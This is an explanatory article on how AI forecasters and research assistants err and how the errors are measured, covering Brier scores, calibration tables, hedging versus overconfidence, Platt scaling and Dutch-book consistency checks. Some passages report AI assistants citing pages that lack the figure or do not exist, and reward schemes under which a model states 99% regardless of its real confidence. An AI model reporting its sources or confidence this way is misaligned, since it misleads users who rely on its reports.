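# Known failure modes of AI forecasters and research assistants, and their use as tests for new models

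## What AI forecasters and research assistants do, and how their errors are measured

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. An AI research assistant is a language model system that finds sources, analyses them or runs experiments, and writes up the result. Companies sell both, and both now do work that people used to commission from human analysts. Both also make errors that recur across questions. A record of those errors might help someone check a new model before relying on it, depending on what counts as an error and how errors are measured.

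### From question to probability

A forecasting run starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for AI systems ("bots"), asked its entrants whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a public share offering (Form S-1) before March 15, 2026. The question comes with detailed conditions, and a system that misreads them will estimate the chance of a different event.

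The model then searches for information. It writes queries, reads the results and, in the better systems, writes further queries based on them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how much search improves a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system's Brier score (a measure of error, explained below; lower is better) was 0.123 without search and 0.114 when the model could choose and revise its own queries. With a weaker search provider and only one round of queries, most of the gain disappeared. Missing the decisive article, or retrieving an outdated one, harms every later step.

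The model then estimates a probability. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model to first write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and only then give a probability. It also reminds the model that the world changes slowly most of the time. A wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) leads to large errors in the forecast at this stage.

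An AI forecaster can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Alur and colleagues attribute this to missed information, too much reliance on a wrong base rate, and the randomness of language models. Developers therefore tend to run a question several times and combine the answers. In the AIA Forecaster, several agents research the question independently. A supervisor agent identifies their disagreements and searches again to resolve them, and a statistical correction then moves the combined probability away from 50%. Combining forecasts can also introduce errors. When Alur and colleagues simply had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did substantially worse than a plain average because it gave outlying forecasts too much weight.

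Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as an estimate of

$$P(Z = 1 \mid I_t)$$

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I_t is the information available before the moment t of the forecast. Nothing from after t may enter. In a live tournament that takes care of itself. In a test on past questions it does not, since the answer can reach the model through its training data or through a search result, a problem called leakage. Alur and colleagues, who tested mostly on past questions, estimated that about 1.65% of their search results gave away something from after the supposed date of the forecast.

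### From request to report

A research run ends with a report instead of a probability, and there is usually no date on which everyone learns the answer. Suppose an investor asks an assistant how long large technology companies take to get from an S-1 filing to their first day of trading. The assistant turns the request into search queries, opens some of the results, extracts dates, combines them into an answer and writes a report with citations.

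Each of these steps can go wrong. If the investor has hinted at the answer they want, the report may lean towards it. The search may favour companies that listed unusually fast, because those made the news. When reading the sources, the assistant may mistake the date of a confidential draft for the date of the public filing. When combining its findings, it may write "typically" on the basis of six cases. Its citation may point to a page that does not contain the figure or does not exist. If the assistant also writes and runs code, the analysis may contain a bug. Since each step builds on the one before, an early error tends to reach the final report, where it is hard to tell apart from the correct statements.

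An AI system can also solve a problem correctly but cite sources poorly. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten correctly, but the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of its solutions.

### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of a forecaster's error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

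$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the probability given for event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 20% on the S-1 question scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if OpenAI files in time and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't reduce. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

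A score on one question, though, is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If the forecaster had answered 5% and the filing had not come, the score would have been 0.0025, far better than the 0.04 for an answer of 20%, even if 20% was the sounder estimate. Judging probabilities therefore takes many questions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. But if 100 independent events each have a 20% chance, it would be unremarkable for anywhere from about 12 to 28 of them to happen, so a hundred forecasts cannot separate a forecaster who is right to say 20% from one who should say 25%.

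A well-calibrated forecaster can also be useless. If a fifth of the questions in a tournament resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16, but those forecasts give no information about any particular question. Researchers usually report the Brier score first and look at calibration separately, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

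### How accurate current forecasters are

The best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with expert humans, mostly within the past year or so. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The result holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08.

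The other large comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions on which AI systems compete with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing them with forecasts from AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting, but the institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing the two periods becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result also supports the institute's finding,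 and it does not have this weakness because both sides answer the same questions in the same season.

Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, compared 527 entries with the market prices that the benchmark supplies for some questions. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by submitting the market price unchanged. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The entries cover two years of models, so these results describe the typical entrant better than the newest. However, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast the tournament's 104 matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score.

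The top-performing AI forecasters are mostly specialised products, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. Tournament questions are also mostly about whether something will happen, while decision-makers more often need to know what will happen if a certain policy passes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse. A newer measurement is still in preparation.

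### What counts as a failure mode

Researchers look for failure modes because they can't tell from an average score what went wrong in the forecasts. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under conditions researchers can describe and reproduce.

A failure mode has to recur, so a single mistake doesn't count. If a forecaster overlooks the deadline in the S-1 question in only one of twenty runs, averaging over several runs will mostly remove the mistake's effect. But suppose it overlooks the deadline in most runs whenever the fine print is longer than a page. Another researcher can then recreate that condition and test for the error, and averaging won't help because the runs all err in the same direction.

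A gap in a model's knowledge is different from an error in handling that gap. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A single date is a simplification, as Alur and colleagues point out, but a usable one. OpenAI gives May 31, 2024 as the cutoff for o3, a model from 2025. Without search, o3 has no information about who won the US presidential election that November, so a response stating this is not a failure. Naming a winner with great confidence is an error, as is treating the previous president as the current one even when the model has been given the news, and such errors can recur.

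The hardest distinction to draw is between faults in the model and faults in its scaffold, the prompts, tools and surrounding program through which people use the model. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, lists both kinds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI agents cannot always read web pages that rely on JavaScript, which better tools should fix. They also sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, which de Neufville expects to be harder to fix. Some scaffold faults are ordinary software bugs, such as an uncaught bug on a rare question format that cost one bot maker roughly $500 in prize money in Metaculus' *FutureEval*.

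Scaffolds have a large effect on results. Metaculus estimates that a good one improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price in the prompt and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

Researchers can test whether a fault lies in the model or the scaffold by keeping the model and changing the scaffold. First Proof did this in effect when it tested ProofCouncil, an elaborate scaffold built around the same GPT-6 Astra. The number of solutions with adequate citations rose from four to seven out of ten, and correct answers rose from seven to nine, while the cost rose from $36 to $1,888. The new scaffold therefore fixed a good part of the citation problem but not all of it, and ten problems are too few to estimate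 how much a scaffold can fix. Comparisons across different papers are even less reliable because authors do not always disclose the scaffold. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of twelve benchmark papers that found such omissions.

### Errors that show at once and errors that wait for an outcome

A reader can catch some errors immediately, such as a citation to a work that does not exist, or probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss that do not add up to 100%. Other errors cannot be seen until the event, since an 80% that should have been 60% looks no different on the page. Reading the model's reasoning is a limited safeguard. Xu and colleagues warn that a tidy sequence of steps can end in a conclusion that the steps do not support, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting because there is no outcome yet to raise suspicion.

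Testing forecasters on questions that have not yet resolved takes weeks or months. ForecastBench needs about ten days to give a new system a preliminary ranking, based only on questions generated from public data series, and 50 days to place it on the main leaderboard. Metaculus's spring tournament ran for more than three months and yielded 99 questions that both humans and bots had answered, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the teams still ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. Detecting a particular bias in a new model will often take longer than comparing two teams overall, because only some of the questions will bring the bias out. Using questions that have already resolved avoids the wait but brings back the danger of leakage.

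Even errors that can be checked for immediately sometimes take a lot of work to find. Checking that a reference exists takes seconds, but checking that it supports the sentence that cites it means reading it. That sort of judgement took thirty specialists two days for the ten problems of First Proof.

When a user reports a bug, a software engineer writes a short piece of code that triggers it, repairs the program until that code runs cleanly, and keeps the code as a regression test. Engineers rerun the test on every new version to see whether the fault has returned or worsened. Over the years a project may collect thousands of these tests, and a computer runs them all whenever someone changes the program, because a change in one place can revive an old fault in another. The bot maker who lost the $500 could have saved one question in the rare format and run every later version of the bot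 on it before entering another tournament. With ordinary software, a single run usually shows whether the fault is back, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to run the prompt repeatedly and count the failures.

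## Overconfidence and hedging in probability forecasts

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify, such as 95% for events that happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who hedges gives probabilities too close to 50%, such as 65% for the same events. Of two papers published a month apart in late 2025, one reported that language models are generally overconfident and the other that they generally hedge. Anyone checking a new model has to work out which error to look for, and whether the correction that helped the last model will help this one.

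### Reading a reliability table

To look for miscalibration, researchers sort the forecasts into bands by stated probability and write beside each band the share of its events that happened. This is a reliability table. Suppose a forecaster states 95% on 100 questions and 80 of the events happen. The table then has one row, with 95% stated and 80% observed, and the Brier score is

$$0.80 \times (0.95-1)^2 + 0.20 \times (0.95-0)^2 = 0.1825$$

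A forecaster who states 95% for events that happen 80% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.1825. Stating 80% would have scored 0.16. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. A forecaster who hedged and stated 65% would also be 15 points off and score 0.1825, so the Brier score does not show whether a forecaster is overconfident or hedging.

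A calibration table, which groups forecasts by probability and shows how often the events in each group happened, can distinguish overconfidence from hedging. When a forecaster is overconfident, events happen less often than forecast in the rows above 50% and more often than forecast in the rows below it. Hedging produces the reverse pattern. If events happen less often than forecast in every row, the forecaster leans towards Yes, which is a separate fault.

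A formula from 1973, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to language models, does the same accounting for a table with many rows:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

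Row k holds the n_k forecasts, out of N, that stated probability p_k, and ō_k is the share of the events in that row that happened. ō is the same share across all questions. Resolution is a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. In the example with one row, resolution is 0, uncertainty is 0.16 and miscalibration is 0.0225.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. A frontier model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved nine of the conjectures, or 10.3%.

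| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Applied to the table's rows, the formula attributes about 0.27 of that to miscalibration. The order of the forecasts was still informative, since a randomly chosen resolved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71% of the time. The forecasts could therefore have helped someone choose which conjectures to spend computing time on, even though the percentages, taken literally, implied more than fifty solutions. The table is poor evidence about forecasts of elections or prices, because predicting one's own success is an unusual forecasting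 task and several of the solved conjectures were closely linked.

Many papers condense the table into a single number, the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each row weighted by its number of forecasts. It does not show whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low, and random variation alone keeps it above zero when the rows contain few forecasts.

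### KalshiBench and the case for overconfidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Nel tested five models on 300 of these questions, all of which resolved after October 1, 2025, later than any of the models' stated training cutoffs. Each model received only the question and its description, and had to answer yes or no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that means.

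Nel reports that all five models were overconfident, and that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was by far the worst, with an expected calibration error of 0.395 against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. It gave a probability of 90% or more on 104 questions, but only 33.7% of those events happened.

Most of that gap is probably an artefact. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a probability of yes below 50% only once. It evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident no was recorded as a confident yes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 seem to have done this sometimes, and Claude hardly at all. The mistake is understandable because tests of factual knowledge commonly ask for the chance that the given answer is right. Nel cites research from 2022 in which larger models were better calibrated on factual questions, but that result does not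 carry over easily to forecasting. On a factual question, a model only has to judge whether its answer is right, whereas a forecast must also allow for the uncertainty of the event.

Nel's paper also includes figures that avoid the problem, because they compare a model's confidence in the answer it rated more likely with how often that answer was right.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
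|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

The overconfidence remains but is smaller, and GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. Claude's reliability table, which can be taken more or less at face value, has the same pattern. Claude put 20 events at 90% or more and 36 at under 10%. On these 56 questions, its confidence averaged about 95%, but it was right on only 43 (77%), close to the result for the forecaster in the worked example. Nel's other result, that four of the five models did worse than someone who always answers 40%, is unreliable because the Brier scores behind it contain the same mix-up.

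### The case for hedging

The evidence for hedging comes mainly from systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example built around GPT-4. The system retrieved news articles, produced six forecasts with different prompts and model versions, and combined them with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts before averaging. On 914 questions that five forecasting platforms published after the models' training cutoffs, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better).

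The raw models were badly calibrated, but the full system was well calibrated on the whole. Most of its calibration error was underconfidence. Events it put near 0% happened even less often than it forecast, and events it put near 100% happened more often. This hurt most on easy questions, where the crowd was almost certain and the system did worse because it rarely gave a very low probability. The system beat the crowd on validation questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246 (lower is better). It also fell behind the crowd as deadlines approached, and Halawi and colleagues suspect that it kept hedging as the evidence became decisive.

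Alur and colleagues make the stronger claim, in their paper on the AIA Forecaster, that language models hedge too much in general. They say a model may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%, and they give two examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3. In the first, o3 estimates whether a bond index will rise within a month, calculates that it does so about 61% of the time, and forecasts 60%. The index rose, but this is weak evidence of hedging because 60% was a sensible forecast and a single rise does not show that it was too low. In the second, o3 calculates that a swimming record which had stood for 14 years was more than 99% likely to survive any given week, then lowers its answer from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". This looks more like hedging, although the Paris Olympics fell within the forecast period, which was some reason for caution.

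The better evidence of hedging is statistical. Alur and colleagues averaged ten forecasts on each of 498 questions and moved every average away from 50% by a fixed rule, which improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. If the averages had been well calibrated, the rule would have worsened the score. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

This shows that the averages were too cautious, but not that the model itself was. The median forecast of human superforecasters was also too cautious. The same kind of correction improved it, and worked best at almost exactly the strength that Alur and colleagues had used.

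### Calibration results from 2026

Later studies also give mixed results on whether models are overconfident or underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, all four agents were underconfident in the result they thought most likely, with expected calibration errors from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. But favourites won more often at that tournament than the betting odds implied, so a forecaster with sound probabilities would also have looked underconfident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tested seven model versions on football matches, found no consistent bias in either direction. The models' ratings of their own confidence still helped to rank forecasts by how likely they were to be right. The result forecast as most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the group with the lowest ratings and 73.1% in the group with the highest.

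*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared six models on several kinds of scientific forecasting question. All six were overconfident on yes-or-no questions and when predicting dates. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated, while most of the others were overconfident. The same model can therefore pass or fail a calibration test depending on the question format.

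### Why the direction differs

Several researchers suspect that overconfidence or hedging comes from the training that follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Nel suspects that raters prefer answers that sound confident, which would produce overconfidence. Alur and colleagues suspect that the same training causes hedging, and Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training does. Since reinforcement learning from human feedback is blamed for both errors, knowing that a model was trained this way doesn't tell us which error to expect. None of the three papers tests its explanation, for instance by comparing one model before and after this stage.

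Developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it with automatically checked answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this training can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by stating 99% every time. One remedy the paper describes is to add a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested rewards of this kind by training versions of a model with different proper scoring rules and evaluating them on 965 held-out forecasting questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower expected calibration error than the original. Calibration can thus change considerably when only the training changes, so a new model may not err in the same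 way as its predecessor.

Longer reasoning is another possible cause of overconfidence. Nel proposes that a model that reasons at length accumulates arguments for its first guess and becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The main evidence for this was GPT-5.2's result, most of which disappears after correcting for the confusion about what the number meant. The three models that Nel describes as using reasoning still have the largest gaps in the corrected comparison, but they come from different companies and differ from the other two in many other ways. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions with short and long reasoning and compare the reliability tables.

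The same forecaster can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the questions. Suppose a model always gives the favourite an 80% chance. If favourites win 90% of the time, the model is hedging, and if they win 65% of the time, it is overconfident. Easy questions therefore tend to make a cautious model look underconfident, while hard ones tend to make a bold model look overconfident. Access to news has a similar effect because it can make questions easier. The models in KalshiBench saw only the question and its description, so many questions were hard for them. Halawi's and Alur's systems could search, and sometimes found articles that nearly settled the question.

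Averaging forecasts increases hedging. Suppose ten runs research a question, eight find the decisive article and state 97%, and two miss it and state 50%. The average is 87.6%, although a forecaster with all the evidence would say 97%. Averaging also removes some of the random error in single forecasts, so it usually improves the Brier score despite the added hedging. The hedging caused by averaging probably explains much of the conflict between the two papers of late 2025, because Nel scored single answers and Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten.

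### Platt scaling

The standard correction for miscalibration is Platt scaling, which applies the same formula to the log odds of every forecast. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80%, for example, has odds of 4 and log odds of 1.386. Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, large and positive near 100%, and large and negative near 0%.

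To apply the correction, one converts the forecast p to log odds, multiplies by a slope a, adds a shift b, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)}}$$

A slope above 1 counteracts hedging by moving forecasts away from 50%, while a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%. The shift raises or lowers all forecasts to correct a lean towards Yes or No. Alur and colleagues used no shift and a slope of √3, about 1.73, which two other researchers had proposed in 2022. These settings raise the log odds of an 80% forecast from 1.386 to 2.401, so it becomes 91.7%. A forecast of 60% becomes 66.9%, and 50% stays the same.

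More often, developers fit the slope and shift to data. They collect forecasts on questions that have already resolved, then use a computer to find the pair of numbers that gives the corrected forecasts the best score. They usually use the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors very heavily. They then apply the same two numbers to new questions. To check whether the correction helps, they need questions that weren't used in the fitting, because any fitted correction looks good on its own data.

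With a positive slope, the method never changes the order of the forecasts, so it cannot correct a model that ranks unlikely events above likely ones. A slope above 1 also worsens forecasts that are on the wrong side of 50%. The method adjusts each probability separately, so the probabilities of a question's possible outcomes may no longer add up to 100%. For example, a slope of √3 changes three equally likely outcomes from 33.3% each to 23.1% each, a total of 69%.

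Metaculus reports in *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) that Platt scaling improved its tournament bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. It also found that 38% of the prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament capped their bots' forecasts at some maximum or minimum. These winners tended to score higher than the winners who didn't.

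The cap limits the loss when a bot misreads a question and is almost certain of the wrong answer, which is a different error from the one Platt scaling corrects. Stating 99.9% instead of 98% improves the Brier score by 0.0004 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.038 when it does not, so one such mistake cancels the gains from more than ninety correct forecasts.

### When the correction outlives the model

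A correction fitted to one model can harm the next if the next errs in the other direction. In the worked example, both forecasters scored 0.1825 on events that happened 80% of the time. A slope of √3 moves the hedger's 65% to 74.5% and improves the score to 0.163, but it moves the overconfident forecaster's 95% to 99.4% and worsens the score to 0.198. The overconfident forecaster needed a slope of about 0.47.

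A correction with a slope of √3 had brought the AIA Forecaster to the level of superforecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the group behind that system (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to search, on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. It made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and made related forecasts contradict each other more.

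The questions had changed along with the model, and Yuan and colleagues corrected GPT-5.1's forecasts without first averaging ten runs. Averaging ten runs without the correction improved the Brier score by 6.6%. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 did, or the √3 correction may mostly have offset the caution that averaging introduces. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The result is the same for a user, because a new release tends to change the model, the scaffold and the questions people ask all at once.

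Other comparisons also suggest that corrections transfer poorly between question sets and models. When Alur and colleagues fitted the slope and shift to Halawi's older questions and applied them to their own, they got about half the improvement they got from fitting on their own questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used questions from the same benchmark and found small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that other standard recalibration methods did not improve a system that was already well calibrated.

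A stronger model will not necessarily need less correction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of series that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and asset prices do. The forecasts they tested spread probability over a range of values.

A fitted slope and shift therefore apply only to one combination of model, scaffold and question type. A developer who stores the uncorrected forecasts can draw up a new reliability table whenever one of the three changes, and can drop the correction if the error has disappeared or reversed. Murphy also tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each question source, which gave Kimi K2.5 slightly larger gains than the ordinary version. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) refits the correction as outcomes arrive, so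 that it can adjust when a forecaster's errors drift. Until a new model's first questions resolve, however, any correction applied to it has to be based on another model's errors.

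## Forecasts that change with the wording of the question

Some errors, unlike miscalibration, can show up as soon as a model answers a second question. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance that OpenAI will file its Form S-1 before March 15. If the forecast rises to 70% because the user mentions that their phone battery is at 90%, the forecaster is anchoring on an irrelevant number. If the forecast falls to 50% when the user asks about a filing "on or before March 14", the forecaster is sensitive to paraphrase. If it also gives a 55% chance that OpenAI will not file in time, its forecasts are logically inconsistent. If its probabilities of Yes are too high across hundreds of different questions, it is biased towards Yes.

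These faults are easy to confuse. The 60% and the 55% might both be too high because the forecaster leans towards Yes, the two wordings might have led it to different articles, or the second run might have differed by chance.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

The probabilities of a filing and of no filing must add up to 100%, but 60% and 55% add up to 115%. If the forecaster had to trade contracts at its own probabilities, a bettor could sell it one contract that pays 1 unit if OpenAI files in time and another that pays 1 unit if OpenAI does not, for a total of 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 units. Exactly one of the contracts pays out, so the bettor would pay 1 unit and keep 0.15 whatever OpenAI does. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor could guarantee a profit by buying both contracts instead.

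A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can make one against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts break the rules of probability. A tester can check for this without knowing the outcomes, even when the events are years away.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a measure of inconsistency on this idea. The 0.15 is not a good measure as it stands, because a bettor facing fixed prices could repeat the trade forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who moves the price with every trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee under these rules. For an event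 with forecast p whose negation has forecast r, it is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)r}\right)$$

With forecasts of 60% for a filing and 55% for no filing, the bettor does best by moving the prices to 52.6% and 47.4%. If OpenAI files, the bettor loses 0.132 on the first contract and gains 0.155 on the second. If it does not, the bettor gains 0.171 on the first and loses 0.148 on the second. The profit is 0.023 either way.

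Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score roughly that, so the forecaster in the example fails. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but score 0.057, more than five times as much. This makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

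### The ten checks

Negation is one of ten checks in the paper. Paleka and colleagues started from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All had resolved by late August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models tested. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions, and another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered each question without seeing the related ones. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each check.

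The conjunction check compares a forecaster's probabilities for two events with its probability that both happen. If the forecaster gives 70% to one event and 60% to the other, its probability for both must be between 30% and 60%. The conditional check is stricter because it allows only one value. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a filing before March 15, and a 40% chance that trading starts by June if the filing meets that deadline, it must give a 20% chance that both happen.

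The table lists five of the checks. The correlations are between how badly forecasters failed a check and their Brier scores, so a high positive number means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. The first figure in each pair is for questions from forecasting sites, and the second is for questions from news articles.

| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score | Checks failed by o1-mini |
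|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| Conjunction | A-and-B lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Conditional | A times B-given-A equals A-and-B | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |

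OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of its time, and it still failed more than half of the negation checks.

### How far consistency tracks accuracy

The conditional check tracked accuracy closely on both sets of questions. The negation check tracked it closely on one set but correlated with it in the wrong direction on the other. For all ten checks together, the correlations with Brier scores were 0.62 and 0.49. These are only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 that Paleka and colleagues found using the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Better models tend to do better at everything, so some correlation would appear even if consistency had no special link to forecasting. The number of forecasters was also small.

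A later study found closer agreement, but it tested only one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would be within a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, then used a computer to search for the most profitable set of bets against each set of answers. In one set, the probability was 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%.

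The bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On this scale, the 60% and 55% forecasts would score 0.075, because the bettor stakes one unit on each of two contracts. The models ranked in nearly the same order by consistency as by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the models may have seen the returns in training.

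The study is still useful to someone who wants a quick test. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy, so telling models apart by consistency takes far less data than by accuracy.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that making one model more consistent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by replacing its contradictory forecasts with the prices the imaginary bettor would have set. The resulting forecaster did better on the consistency checks used to correct it, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

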